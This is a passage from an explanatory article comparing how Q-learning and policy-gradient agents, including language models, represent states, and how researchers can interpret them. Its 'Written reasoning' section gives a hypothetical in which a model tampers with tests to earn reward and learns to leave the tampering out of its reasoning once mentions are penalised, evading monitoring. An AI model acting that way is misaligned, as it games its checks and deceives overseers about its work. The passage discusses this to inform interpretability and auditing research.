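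The paper describes the link between equivalence and transfer as a correlation. DQN and PPO differ in many ways that could affect transfer to a second game, including how they explore and reuse data. The paper proposes testing the link directly by training PPO with an extra objective that makes it represent equivalent states similarly, then checking whether it transfers better.

Some evidence also counts against a general advantage for value-based representations. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) grouped states that had the same optimal Q-value for every action in one combination-lock task. When the correct combination changed, the old groups didn't speed up learning. Such groups can even prevent an agent from finding the best policy, because two states that lead to equal returns may lead to different returns after the reward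 changes.

### A test by prompting

Halvagal and colleagues also looked for both kinds of grouping in a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They gave it a written description of a small maze, asked it to find the goal, and recorded its activations for different starting points. States with the same best action had similar activations under all six formats of the description. Equivalent states stood out clearly only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree, and less clearly when it listed the connections in order.

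This experiment changed the prompt but not the weights, so it can't show how either learning rule affects a language model. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that PPO or GRPO might make a model's representations more action-based but cause them to lose some general structure. Testing that would require comparing one model's activations on the same prompts before and after training with each rule.

### Written reasoning

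Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an observer a kind of evidence that neither the DQN nor the PPO agent in the maze provides. They can do this because they have learned from human text, not because of the learning rule. A model trained with TBRM, which treats logits as Q-values, writes out its reasoning just as one trained with GRPO does.

A model's written reasoning can include information that a Q-value lacks. A model might write that it is going right because a reward of 3 lies beyond the next room, which gives both the expected event and the size of the reward. But an outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can earn it even if the text is wrong about how it reached that answer. An observer can test the reasoning by changing the stated fact, such as by moving the reward in the prompt, or by editing the reasoning before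 the model continues. If the model makes the same choice after the stated reason is removed, that reason probably wasn't decisive.

Basing reward on the reasoning itself can make the reasoning less informative under either learning rule. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task succeeds half the time and earns 0.5 on average, while tampering with the tests always earns 1. A developer then deducts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions tampering, so tampering still earns 1 if the reasoning doesn't mention it. A policy gradient raises the probability of this unmentioned tampering, and accurate Q-values rank it highest. A Q-learner's forecast of 1 would show that the model predicts success, but not that the success would come from cheating.

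OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and stresses the need for auditing methods that use more than a model's written reasoning.

### What to look for

In a Q-learner, a researcher can start with the gap between the two highest forecasts, because the agent's greedy choice can change only if the order of its forecasts changes. The researcher can then trace which inputs and hidden features affect that gap. For the delivery robot, they could cover the stairs in the camera image and check whether the forecast for driving on rises from 0 towards 10. If it doesn't, the network may be detecting the staircase from something else, such as the colour of the wall.

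Halvagal and colleagues' results suggest looking inside a Q-learner for groups of states with similar prospects, which can reveal mistakes before the agent makes them. If the network groups an icy ramp with a dry one, it will probably forecast the same return for both, and a researcher can test that prediction in a simulator. Anyone who controls the training can also record a belief map during it, which is much harder to reconstruct later.

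A researcher studying a policy-gradient agent has to do more work on what separates one action from another. They can look for the smallest change to the input that makes the agent act differently, and for the hidden features that change with it. Any forecast of reward inside the network is a hypothesis to test. If a probe can predict the eventual return from the hidden layers of a GRPO-trained model, the researcher can next alter what the probe reads and see whether the model's choices change, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban plans. The same test works for a critic that shares its layers with the policy.

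PPO tended to group states by action, so a policy network may represent a harmless left turn in a corridor and a vital one at the stairs in nearly the same way. A researcher looking for a feature that marks danger should therefore compare situations that call for the same action but have very different stakes. A researcher who compared a left turn at the stairs with a right turn in the corridor could easily find a feature for turning left instead.
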